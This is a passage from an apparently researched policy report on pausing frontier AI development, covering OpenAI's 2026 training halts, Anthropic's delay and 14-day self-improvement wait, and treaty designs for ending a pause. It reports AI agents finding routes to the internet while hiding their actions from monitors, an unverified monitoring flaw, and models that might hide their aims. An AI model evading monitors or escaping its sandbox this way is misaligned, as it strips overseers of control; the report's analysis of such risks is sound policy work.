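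OpenAI came closest to publishing a pass mark on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, when it wrote that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. The claim allows for routes that take effort and for routes that the monitors would notice. That is reasonable where several defenses back each other up, but it makes the monitors essential. OpenAI might have accepted the same result as a condition on 20 September, but because it published no pass mark then, outsiders cannot tell whether it set the standard before or after seeing what the agents found.

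A list of repaired flaws also gives little indication of how many remain. Security teams can estimate that number by having two groups search separately and counting the flaws that both find. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25 different flaws, so about five probably remain. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently, but two teams of agents built on the same model may notice and overlook the same flaws. If their lists shared 14 flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would be 21.4 and the number found 21, so the system would appear to have almost no flaws left. A written condition could therefore require one of the teams to use another company's models or human testers.

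METR and Redwood had carried out their pilot review before the September incident. According to The Straits Times, one of the vulnerabilities whose fixes they had not verified could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The monitors in that review may differ from the ones OpenAI relied on in October, but the case for restarting depended on monitoring, and outsiders had recently found a fault in OpenAI's monitoring.

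The public can confirm at least one result of the halt, although only people OpenAI lets in can see the changes to its own network. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. After OpenAI informed them, they released updated versions and published a record of the flaw.

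### Anthropic's delay and its movable date

Before Anthropic's delay, Amodei argued for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he still considers the 2023 pause letter premature, because models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared using them to study alignment risks with learning human psychology from bacteria. He came to support pacing because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build the next one with no human involvement.

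The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei conceded that they were needed because, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

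On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

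In this report's terms, Anthropic's pause is a fixed-term pause with a condition attached to its end. Its training is due to start in January unless the company finds a reason to wait longer, whereas under the default OpenAI chose in September, training was to stay paused until the company had gained confidence. Under Anthropic's arrangement, people who think the work is unfinished have to argue against a date that everyone else has planned around. The difference may be small in practice, since each company's leadership makes its own decision.

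Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since it could include thousands of outdated software packages and only a handful of dangerous flaws. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the hold on releases will last until the company is better at flagging misuse.

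Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic seldom has to pause under its February policy, which requires a pause only when the company has a significant lead. The November delay looks like a voluntary decision made outside that policy. Anthropic deserves more credit for a delay it was not required to make, but it is also harder to rely on the company to do the same next time.

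### A waiting period for self-improvement

Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model to help make later ones more capable. Unlike the other pauses, this one recurs with every model that "advances the frontier". Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The law he wants would set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker.

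He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait could work this way if the new model were needed to build its successor, because work on the successor would then start only when the wait ended.

| Days needed to build a successor | Total with a 14-day wait | Total with a 60-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 134 | 180 | 210 |
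| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |

When each generation takes four months, a 14-day wait adds only 12% to the time. If AI cut the work to five days, the same wait would nearly quadruple the time. A company could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait or four with a 90-day wait, however fast its research became. The rule therefore causes little delay now and would matter most if development sped up dramatically. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because older models would keep helping during the wait.

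Anthropic's rule applies to new models that advance the frontier, and the company alone decides which models qualify. A company that improves one model a little every week has to decide when the changes add up to such a model. A measure of progress such as the one Pachocki proposed could help an outsider judge. The wait gives people time to study the model, but it ends after 14 days even if they have learned nothing or found something alarming, unless the company chooses to act. An agency with the power to extend the wait could correct that.

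### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz objects that the danger from authoritarian states is a reason against a pause by one company or one country, but much less of a reason against a pause that includes China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. He also says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it could not. This second criticism is more damaging, because nobody can test whether the condition for stopping has been met when that condition is a change in Anthropic's belief, and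 Anthropic has strong commercial reasons not to change it.

Amodei's own plan for legislation nevertheless contains a conditional pause. His fifth principle, as WPXI quotes it, would slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. A developer whose model reached a threshold would have to stop until its safeguards caught up. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, except that a law would also bind its competitors. Amodei therefore objects to halting all development, or to halting it unilaterally, but supports stopping particular models until they meet requirements.

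Six weeks earlier, Anthropic was promoting a much weaker rule. The technology blog Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, first reported by Politico on 16 October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the November essay would put much of it on the developer. Amodei has not yet offered bill text for the essay's speed limit, so it is hard to know which version Anthropic would support in a negotiation.

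Others distrust the regulator more than the company. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow will protect those laboratories from competition.

### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic has not said that anyone will record or publish which jobs used a new model during the wait, and the company itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research.

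Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing prospectus on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus does not establish the dates, and protection against theft is only one of the two reasons Amodei gave in November.

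The blog also argues that the delay probably did not cost Anthropic much. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the delayed training run would not have led to products for customers until much later. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. That is poor evidence about the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them. A company can also delay a run for good safety reasons and still benefit from the publicity.

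Outside evaluators could answer part of this criticism. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. These findings support Amodei's case for a speed limit but do not verify the delay, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz observes that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The dates of a training run are much less sensitive than its methods. An evaluator could use the computing cluster's logs to confirm when pretraining began and which jobs used a new model in its first 14 days, without revealing the methods.

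### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Judge | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of models for deployment, August | Attack on Hugging Face and evidence of possibly critical cyber capability | None published beforehand | OpenAI | Two weeks | METR and Redwood assessed the July incident, with no say over the restart |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The same | Validated safeguards and "more evidence of alignment", with no amount given | OpenAI | Until 28 August | The same |
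| OpenAI, frontier training, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 11 days | Pilot review before the incident, with fixes unverified |
| Anthropic, pretraining of the next model | No incident | Satisfaction with progress on security and alignment by January | Anthropic | At least six weeks | None announced for the dates |
| Anthropic, wait before a new model helps to build successors | Completion of a model that "advances the frontier" | None, as the wait ends after a set time | Anthropic | 14 days | None announced |

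These cases are good evidence that a company can stop important work, find security flaws and repair many of them within weeks. Engineers knew what a flaw was, had tools to search for one and could test whether a repair worked. The cases are weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient, because OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after weeks of hardening and had to stop again 23 days later.

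The 2026 pauses provide almost no information about how long a pause would last if its end depended on an open research problem, such as determining a model's real goals, because no company waited for a result of that kind. Alignment was among the conditions for OpenAI's largest run and for Anthropic's delay, but neither company published an alignment test that a model could fail. Anthropic can count the security issues it has closed, but it has no comparable unit for how well a model is aligned.

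When research had not produced a good enough answer, OpenAI changed how it trained its models instead of extending the halt. It decided to keep frontier training offline because of "the current state of alignment research", along with the state of monitoring and internet security, and this let it resume on 1 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the restriction will remain until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not described those safeguards, so the part of its response that depends most on unfinished research has no end date or published test.

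## Adding review dates, extensions and a way out

OpenAI has set no date for reconsidering its decision to keep frontier training offline. A pause with a precise test for resuming can also lack a review date. If the pause can end only when the requirement is met, nobody knows what to do when the requirement stops being useful.

Researchers may never meet a requirement for resuming, because the problem is too hard or has no solution of the kind the drafters expected. The requirement may be badly written, like the first draft of the audit condition, so that developers can meet it without making anything safer. Or a country outside the agreement may approach the limit while everyone inside is still waiting, so that the pause no longer prevents the danger and only affects who reaches it first. Drafters can prepare for these cases with review dates, a procedure for rewriting requirements and a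 right to withdraw.

### What happens if a review ends without a decision

A review date only obliges people to meet. If they can't agree, the default applies, and disagreement becomes more likely with every government that has a veto. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, which makes 33 governments. If all of them must consent to an extension and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all 33 agree is 0.98^33, or 51%, so the pause would have about an even chance of lapsing at each review. If the limit instead stays in place until all 33 agree to raise it, the same 2% chance of refusal would block about half of all increases, including ones that nearly everyone considers safe.

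A pause that lapses by default favors developers with a training run ready to start. It also pressures supporters of the pause to accept weak requirements, since the alternative is none. If the pause instead continues by default, it favors people who think resuming would be catastrophic, but also the companies with the best existing models, because no new model can replace their products. It also gives developers who want to resume a good reason to fund the safety research that would let them, and a reason to cheat.

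If an agreement doesn't say how it ends, the 1969 convention on the law of treaties generally requires every party's consent to end it. Finke points out an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks one likely scenario is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance to overtake its members. But drafters already discuss that possibility, so a government could hardly claim it was unforeseen. An agreement should therefore cover it explicitly.

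### Finke's five-year term

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. At the start, the parties create an organization to write the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions must cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape human control. The governments must then approve the conditions, because Finke worries that an organization acting alone could make them too strict or too lax. If the governments cannot agree by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

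The extension also requires agreement, so the limit lapses by default. A government that wants to resume can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the term to run out. Finke suggests the parties could let a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity seems unlikely. That would remove most vetoes, though the United States and China would probably insist on keeping theirs. Finke does not say what happens if the governments are still deadlocked after the two extra years.

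New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a similar schedule, with a ten-year term and one possible extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it shortly before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

The idea of writing the conditions later comes from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In 1985, governments were too uncertain about the problem to commit to specific restrictions, so they committed to research. Two years later, they agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The limit would apply from the first day, and the parties would write the conditions for lifting it later. Seeing how safety research goes under the limit might also help them write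 better conditions.

The ozone treaties are a weaker precedent for ending a pause than for starting one. Governments wanted to eliminate the harmful chemicals, so nobody had to decide when it would be safe to produce them again. None of the eight treaty regimes in Finke's survey includes criteria for ending the treaty once its goal is met. Their drafters relied on expiry dates and withdrawal clauses instead, as these examples show.

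| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has withdrawn, but parties accuse each other of violations |
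| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | The Soviet Union collapsed and later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after an initial three | The United States left, returned and gave notice again |

Finke would let a government withdraw on four months' notice if it cites extraordinary events, because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, since governments have used these clauses in ways that others disputed.

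The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data center. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. William Fithian, one of the proponents of a chip-based pause, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months. If the outsider builds for four months and trains for five, it has a new model after nine months. A signatory that gives notice on the day construction begins can start training four months later, in data centers it already has, and finish at about the same time as the outsider. With a year's notice, it could not start until three months after the outsider had finished.

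Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 72% of which had longer notice periods. A short period helps a government respond to an outsider, but gives the other signatories little time to respond to that government's withdrawal.

### An agreement prepared to last decades

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also bans research that would make AI more capable or training more efficient, because they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year.

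Its authors leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have a record, built over years, of successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts have reached an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- One globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

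Governments could add requirements on unemployment, concentrated power and international stability. Each one would let the agreement address more of the possible harm, but would also be another condition that might never be met.

Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They plan for a halt lasting decades because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and because leaders can end a long agreement early if the work goes well. These are good reasons to be able to continue the halt, but they do not show that it will need to last decades.

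Scher and colleagues question the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research. They doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to rely on. More capable systems would have a better chance of solving it, but building them carries the risk the pause is meant to prevent.

The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but the conference could not change the agreement. Amendments would need a consensus of the Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members, so either could keep the restrictions in place. Scher and colleagues want this because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But a government could also block a safe resumption because the halt hurts its rival more.

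A government may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it must spend that year giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to resume would therefore do better to start in secret than to give notice and lose its chips, so Finke's concern about cheating applies here.

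The two designs respond differently when an outsider is catching up. Finke lets the signatories leave and compete. Scher and colleagues rely on the signatories to stop the outsider, by force as a last resort, but admit that this might fail. Leaders might then have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

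### A pause built into the chips

The ten-year pause proposed in October 2026 would make it physically difficult to resume training, because all new AI chips would be inference-only, with limits on the operations that training needs. Governments would monitor older chips and gradually retire them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint) that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

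They think governments could enforce it because so few companies make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Cheating on a scale that matters would also be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, and a country could not easily pass off such a run as ordinary customer use. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so.

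If a treaty lapsed suddenly, data centers with inference-only chips could not start training right away, because their owners would first have to order new chips and wait for factories to produce them. That makes a sudden restart much less likely, and other governments would probably notice the preparations. The same delay would also slow a restart if researchers solved alignment early or an outsider started to catch up.

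Eichengreen and colleagues suggest keeping some research going in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These preserves could also make the pause easier to end, since they would maintain some working equipment and people who know how to use it. They would have to stay small, because a preserve large enough to train a frontier model would be an obvious target for any government planning to break the agreement.

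The design would also create businesses that benefit from a longer pause. Inference chips with a particular model built into them now lose much of their value when a better model appears, but during a pause they would remain useful for years. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that developers of existing frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. When the ten years ended, these developers and the owners of model-specific chips could be among the strongest supporters of an extension, whatever safety researchers had found.

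### How two scientific moratoria ended

Biologists have halted research and later resumed it. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The Asilomar conference agreed on provisional rules in February 1975. According to Scher and colleagues, these rules prohibited some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded.

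The second moratorium was on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS until it adopted a new policy. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals individually.

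In both cases, officials allowed work to resume once they had written rules for it, although nobody had proved that the experiments were safe. Some of the recombinant DNA work did depend on a technical result. The 1976 guidelines required certain experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's research group engineered a suitable strain. But most of the permitted work could go ahead in ordinary or specially secured laboratories.

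Rules can end a pause without convincing critics that the problem has been solved. The dispute over gain-of-function research continued after the rules for it were adopted, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, pending another policy.

These cases are encouraging for an AI pause that waits for better security or a working system of inspections, because experts can write standards for both and companies can meet them with existing engineering. The cases provide much less evidence about a pause that waits for a solution to alignment. The biologists already knew several ways to keep a microbe inside a laboratory, so a committee could choose among them, but a committee cannot draft a method for aligning superintelligence if researchers have not discovered one.

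### How a temporary pause could become permanent

In the 2023 forum debate, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause on AI. By this he meant legal restrictions with no predictable end that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban development openly or keep extending a supposedly temporary pause. They could also set requirements that nobody could meet, which would have the same effect as a ban.

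Barnett thought a pause would naturally be extended if developers had to prove a system safe, because an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could meet that standard even within decades. His argument is strongest against requirements that demand certainty. A drafter can weaken the argument by stating an acceptable level of risk, although someone still has to estimate the system's risk convincingly.

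One of his examples is Germany, which ordered a three-month halt at some nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to phase out nuclear power. The case shows how quickly a short measure can become permanent, but it is less surprising given that Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the plants' operating lives only months before the accident.

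The halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958 is a poor example of a pause that nobody could end, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. The permanent ban on tests above ground came from a treaty that governments negotiated two years later, and few people now regret it. A drafter who worries about Barnett's scenario should therefore distinguish between a pause that governments have decided to continue and one that continues because they never reconsider it, since review dates only help with the second.

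Barnett also argued that a very long pause would need increasingly intrusive enforcement. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford a dangerous training run, so inspectors have to watch more people. He expected that preventing such runs for more than a few decades might take a global police state. Scher and colleagues share part of this concern. They argue that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if training kept getting more efficient, and that monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. They propose restricting research now so that nobody has to monitor home computers later, but this would require governments to monitor researchers.

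### Overhang and gradual resumption

A long pause may also become more dangerous to end. A commenter on the website of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. In many other fields, progress depends on research into the technology itself, so little accumulates when research stops.

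How much accumulates during a pause depends on which activities stop. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the historical trend Scher and colleagues cite, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After five years, a developer with the same budget could make the following jump.

| What stops for five years | Stored gain from better methods | Stored gain from cheaper hardware | Combined jump |
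|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new models, while research and chip production continue | 243 times | 4 times | 972 times |
| Only training runs above a fixed number of operations | None, because developers use better methods during the pause | 4 times | 4 times |
| Training and all research into better methods | None | 4 times | 4 times |

The first row is probably too high, because researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them in large runs. The second row shows a much smaller jump only because models keep improving throughout the pause. Under the chip-based pause, developers couldn't use any stored gains immediately, because they would have few chips to train on.

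Barnett thought overhang would make an indefinite pause more likely. Governments would see that ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, so they would extend it. The extension would make the potential jump larger and the decision to resume even harder.

Finke proposes raising the limit gradually. If an authority allowed effective compute to double every six months, releasing a stored gain of about 1,000 times would take five years. Each increase would be small enough to study, but the limit and inspections would have to continue for five more years, and rivals would have to stay patient throughout.

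Each increase in the limit also shortens the breakout time, which *AI breakout time* proposes using to set limits. In the earlier example, the breakout time was three years with the limit at 60% of the way to a dangerous system and one year with it at 80%. If a government gave four months' notice, respected the limit during that period and then raced ahead, the others would have 40 months to react in the first case and 16 in the second. The authority may therefore need to raise the limit in smaller steps and inspect more often as it gets higher.

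Another reply is to slow development permanently instead of stopping and restarting it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) treats a complete pause as a stopgap until regulators have rules that let training resume. Under one proposal, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. They would publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving that work to its competitors.

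Another proposal would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would have its largest effect once AI was speeding up research dramatically, whereas fixed shares of computing power gain most of their time while models are still relatively weak. AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable at the later stage, because researchers would have stronger models to help them.

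With a slowdown, nobody has to decide when to restart. But regulators have to keep deciding how much risk to accept, and a longer period can increase the total risk. AI Futures Project gives the example of three companies that each run a 1% risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month. If these risks are independent, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months and 84% after five years. A slowdown therefore makes the world safer only if the monthly risk falls enough to offset the extra months. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the threshold as evidence comes in, which raises the same questions about evidence and deadlock as lifting a pause.

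### A model clause

The following clause combines requirements with reviews and a default. The numbers are illustrative, and the annexes would contain the technical details.

1. No party may allow anyone in its territory to train a model above the limit in Annex A.
2. The council raises the limit by one step when independent assessors confirm that developers have met every requirement in Annex B for that step. It waits at least six months between steps.
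3. The parties review the limit and the requirements every two years. Three months before each review, the assessors publish the evidence on every requirement, the estimated risk of taking the next step and the estimated cost of waiting another two years.
4. Two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, may rewrite a requirement at a review. Developers must meet the new version with tests that they register and run after the change.
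5. If a review ends without a decision, the limit stays the same until the next review. If three reviews in a row end without a decision, the limit rises by one step, unless the assessors estimate that the risk of that step exceeds the threshold in Annex C.
6. If the assessors find that a developer outside the agreement could reach the limit within 12 months, the parties meet within 30 days to decide whether to change the limit or act against that developer.
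7. A party may withdraw on four months' notice if it states the extraordinary events that justify its decision. The limit and all inspections continue to apply to that party during those months.

The fifth paragraph contains the hardest choice. For the first six years, deadlock keeps the limit in place. After that, people who want a permanent halt can no longer get it by blocking every decision, so they have to argue for it or show that the risk is too high. People who want to resume gain only one step from deadlock, so they still have a reason to meet the requirements. The exception for high risk gives the assessors a great deal of power, and both sides would try to influence who is chosen.

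Someone who shares Scher and colleagues' fears would delete the second sentence of that paragraph, since it could raise the limit before developers had met the requirements. Barnett would probably want that sentence to apply after the first failed review. Better drafting cannot satisfy both, because they disagree about whether it is worse to raise the limit too early or too late.

The fourth paragraph lets the parties repair a bad requirement but prevents a developer from proposing a requirement that its existing test results satisfy. The sixth paragraph guarantees only a meeting, because nobody can say in advance whether it will be safer to compete with an outsider or to stop one. The four months' notice in the seventh paragraph suits governments that cannot reliably stop outsiders. If they could, they might prefer the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose.

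Two years between reviews is long enough to repair a faulty monitor or write a security standard. But if a requirement depends on a discovery, several reviews could pass with no visible progress, and the parties would not know whether the research was failing or just slow.

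## Estimating how long the requirements will take

Governments will want a rough idea of how long a conditional pause will last before they agree to one, and drafters need an estimate to decide how far apart to schedule reviews. The standard method in project planning is to list the necessary tasks, give each a range of times, mark which ones depend on others, and compare the result with how long similar projects took. This works well when people know how to do each task and are unsure only about how long it will take. For several of the proposed requirements for resuming AI development, people are also unsure how to meet them.

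### From a list to a schedule

The schedule below uses invented numbers. For each range, the planner thinks the work has a 10% chance of being finished within the shorter time and a 90% chance within the longer one.

| Requirement | Range in years | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Protect model weights and training environments from intruders | 1 to 3 | Nothing |
| B. Set up inspections of AI chips | 2 to 4 | Nothing |
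| C. Find a method that detects aims a model is hiding | 2 to 10 | Nothing |
| D. Test the auditors on models with planted aims | 1 to 2 | C |
| E. Audit the model that a developer wants to build or release | 0.5 to 1 | A, B and D |

Work on A, B and C can go on at the same time, so the planner does not add up all five ranges. The pause lasts as long as the slowest chain, which is usually C, D and E. Those three take 3.5 years in total at the lower ends of their ranges and 13 years at the upper ends. Thirteen years is a little pessimistic, because all three are unlikely to take their longest times unless the same difficulty delays them all. Halving the time for A would rarely shorten the pause, even though A may be where a company can most easily show progress.

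The planner also has to know what people mean by an estimate. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a study in which software developers estimated how long a programming task would take and then said what their estimate meant. For 37% of them, it was the time needed if there were no unexpected problems. For 27% it was the most likely time, for 5% a time that had even odds of being enough, and for 9% a time that was very likely to be enough. The remaining 22% did not know what they had meant. If safety researchers are no more consistent, "five years" could mean anything from a best case to a near certainty. Drafters should therefore ask for dates with probabilities, such as the years by which success is 50% and 90% likely.

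Adding up the most likely times is another common mistake. As Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out, a two-hour task can take six hours longer than expected but cannot take six hours less. Suppose three requirements must be met one after another, and each independently has a 70% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of taking six. The most likely times add up to six years, but there is only a 34% chance that all three take two years, and the average total is 9.6 years.

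### The planning fallacy

People often expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, as well as one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as badly as possible.

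| Prediction | Average predicted time | Average actual time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case dates. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally took longer.

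The same happened with ordinary tasks that another group of students meant to finish within a week. School assignments took an average of 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been 74% confident of meeting their predictions for school assignments, but met only 37% of those predictions.

Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up and 7% were about past projects. In another experiment, students had to do a one-hour computer assignment within one or two weeks. Reminding them of past assignments did not remove their optimism. It disappeared only among students who also worked out when they would finish if this assignment went like earlier ones, and described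 how that might happen. Those students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while students who got no such instructions predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

However, the exercise did not make individual predictions more accurate. The average error was 1.9 days with the exercise and 1.8 without it, because predictions were now too long about as often as they were too short. This balance helps someone who plans hundreds of projects and needs an accurate total. Governments planning a single pause could remove the bias from their estimate and still be wrong by many years.

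Students finished the computer assignment after an average of 9.1 days when they were given two weeks and 4.3 days when they were given one. They knew how to do the work and only had to decide when to do it. A review date might also get a company to make a security repair it has been putting off, but it won't produce a method that nobody has discovered.

Optimism is less universal than these experiments suggest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research and found an average error of 20% to 30%, with no general tendency to predict too little time. People often overestimate how long small tasks will take, but for projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20%. Selection may explain part of this overrun, because people are more likely to start a project if they expect it to be quick. Governments choosing among possible requirements could make the same mistake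 by favoring those whose supporters promise the fastest results.

A 20% overrun would extend a ten-year pause to twelve years, which governments could probably manage. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also found that errors are large mainly where people have little experience with the kind of work, and nobody has experience aligning a superintelligence.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past projects whose durations a planner uses to predict how long a new one will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long such projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the new one, or better still, asking an experienced outsider. However, observers in the last experiment by Buehler and colleagues overestimated how long the work would take, even though they relied more on past experience than the people doing it did.

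Yudkowsky's advice applies to projects that are broadly similar to earlier ones. A company that has to secure its data centers can look at earlier security programs. Choosing a suitable reference class for detecting hidden aims is much harder. Someone who compares the task with building a better spam filter will expect it to take a few years, while someone who compares it with a famous open problem in mathematics will expect decades. The estimate then mostly reflects what the person already believed about the difficulty.

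Planners also have to include the projects that failed. Suppose six of ten similar projects succeeded, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 years, and the other four had produced nothing after 20. The median for the successful projects is five years. The median for all ten lies between 9 and 14 years, because five had succeeded by year 9 and the sixth took until year 14. A list of famous discoveries contains no failures, so it makes research look faster than it is.

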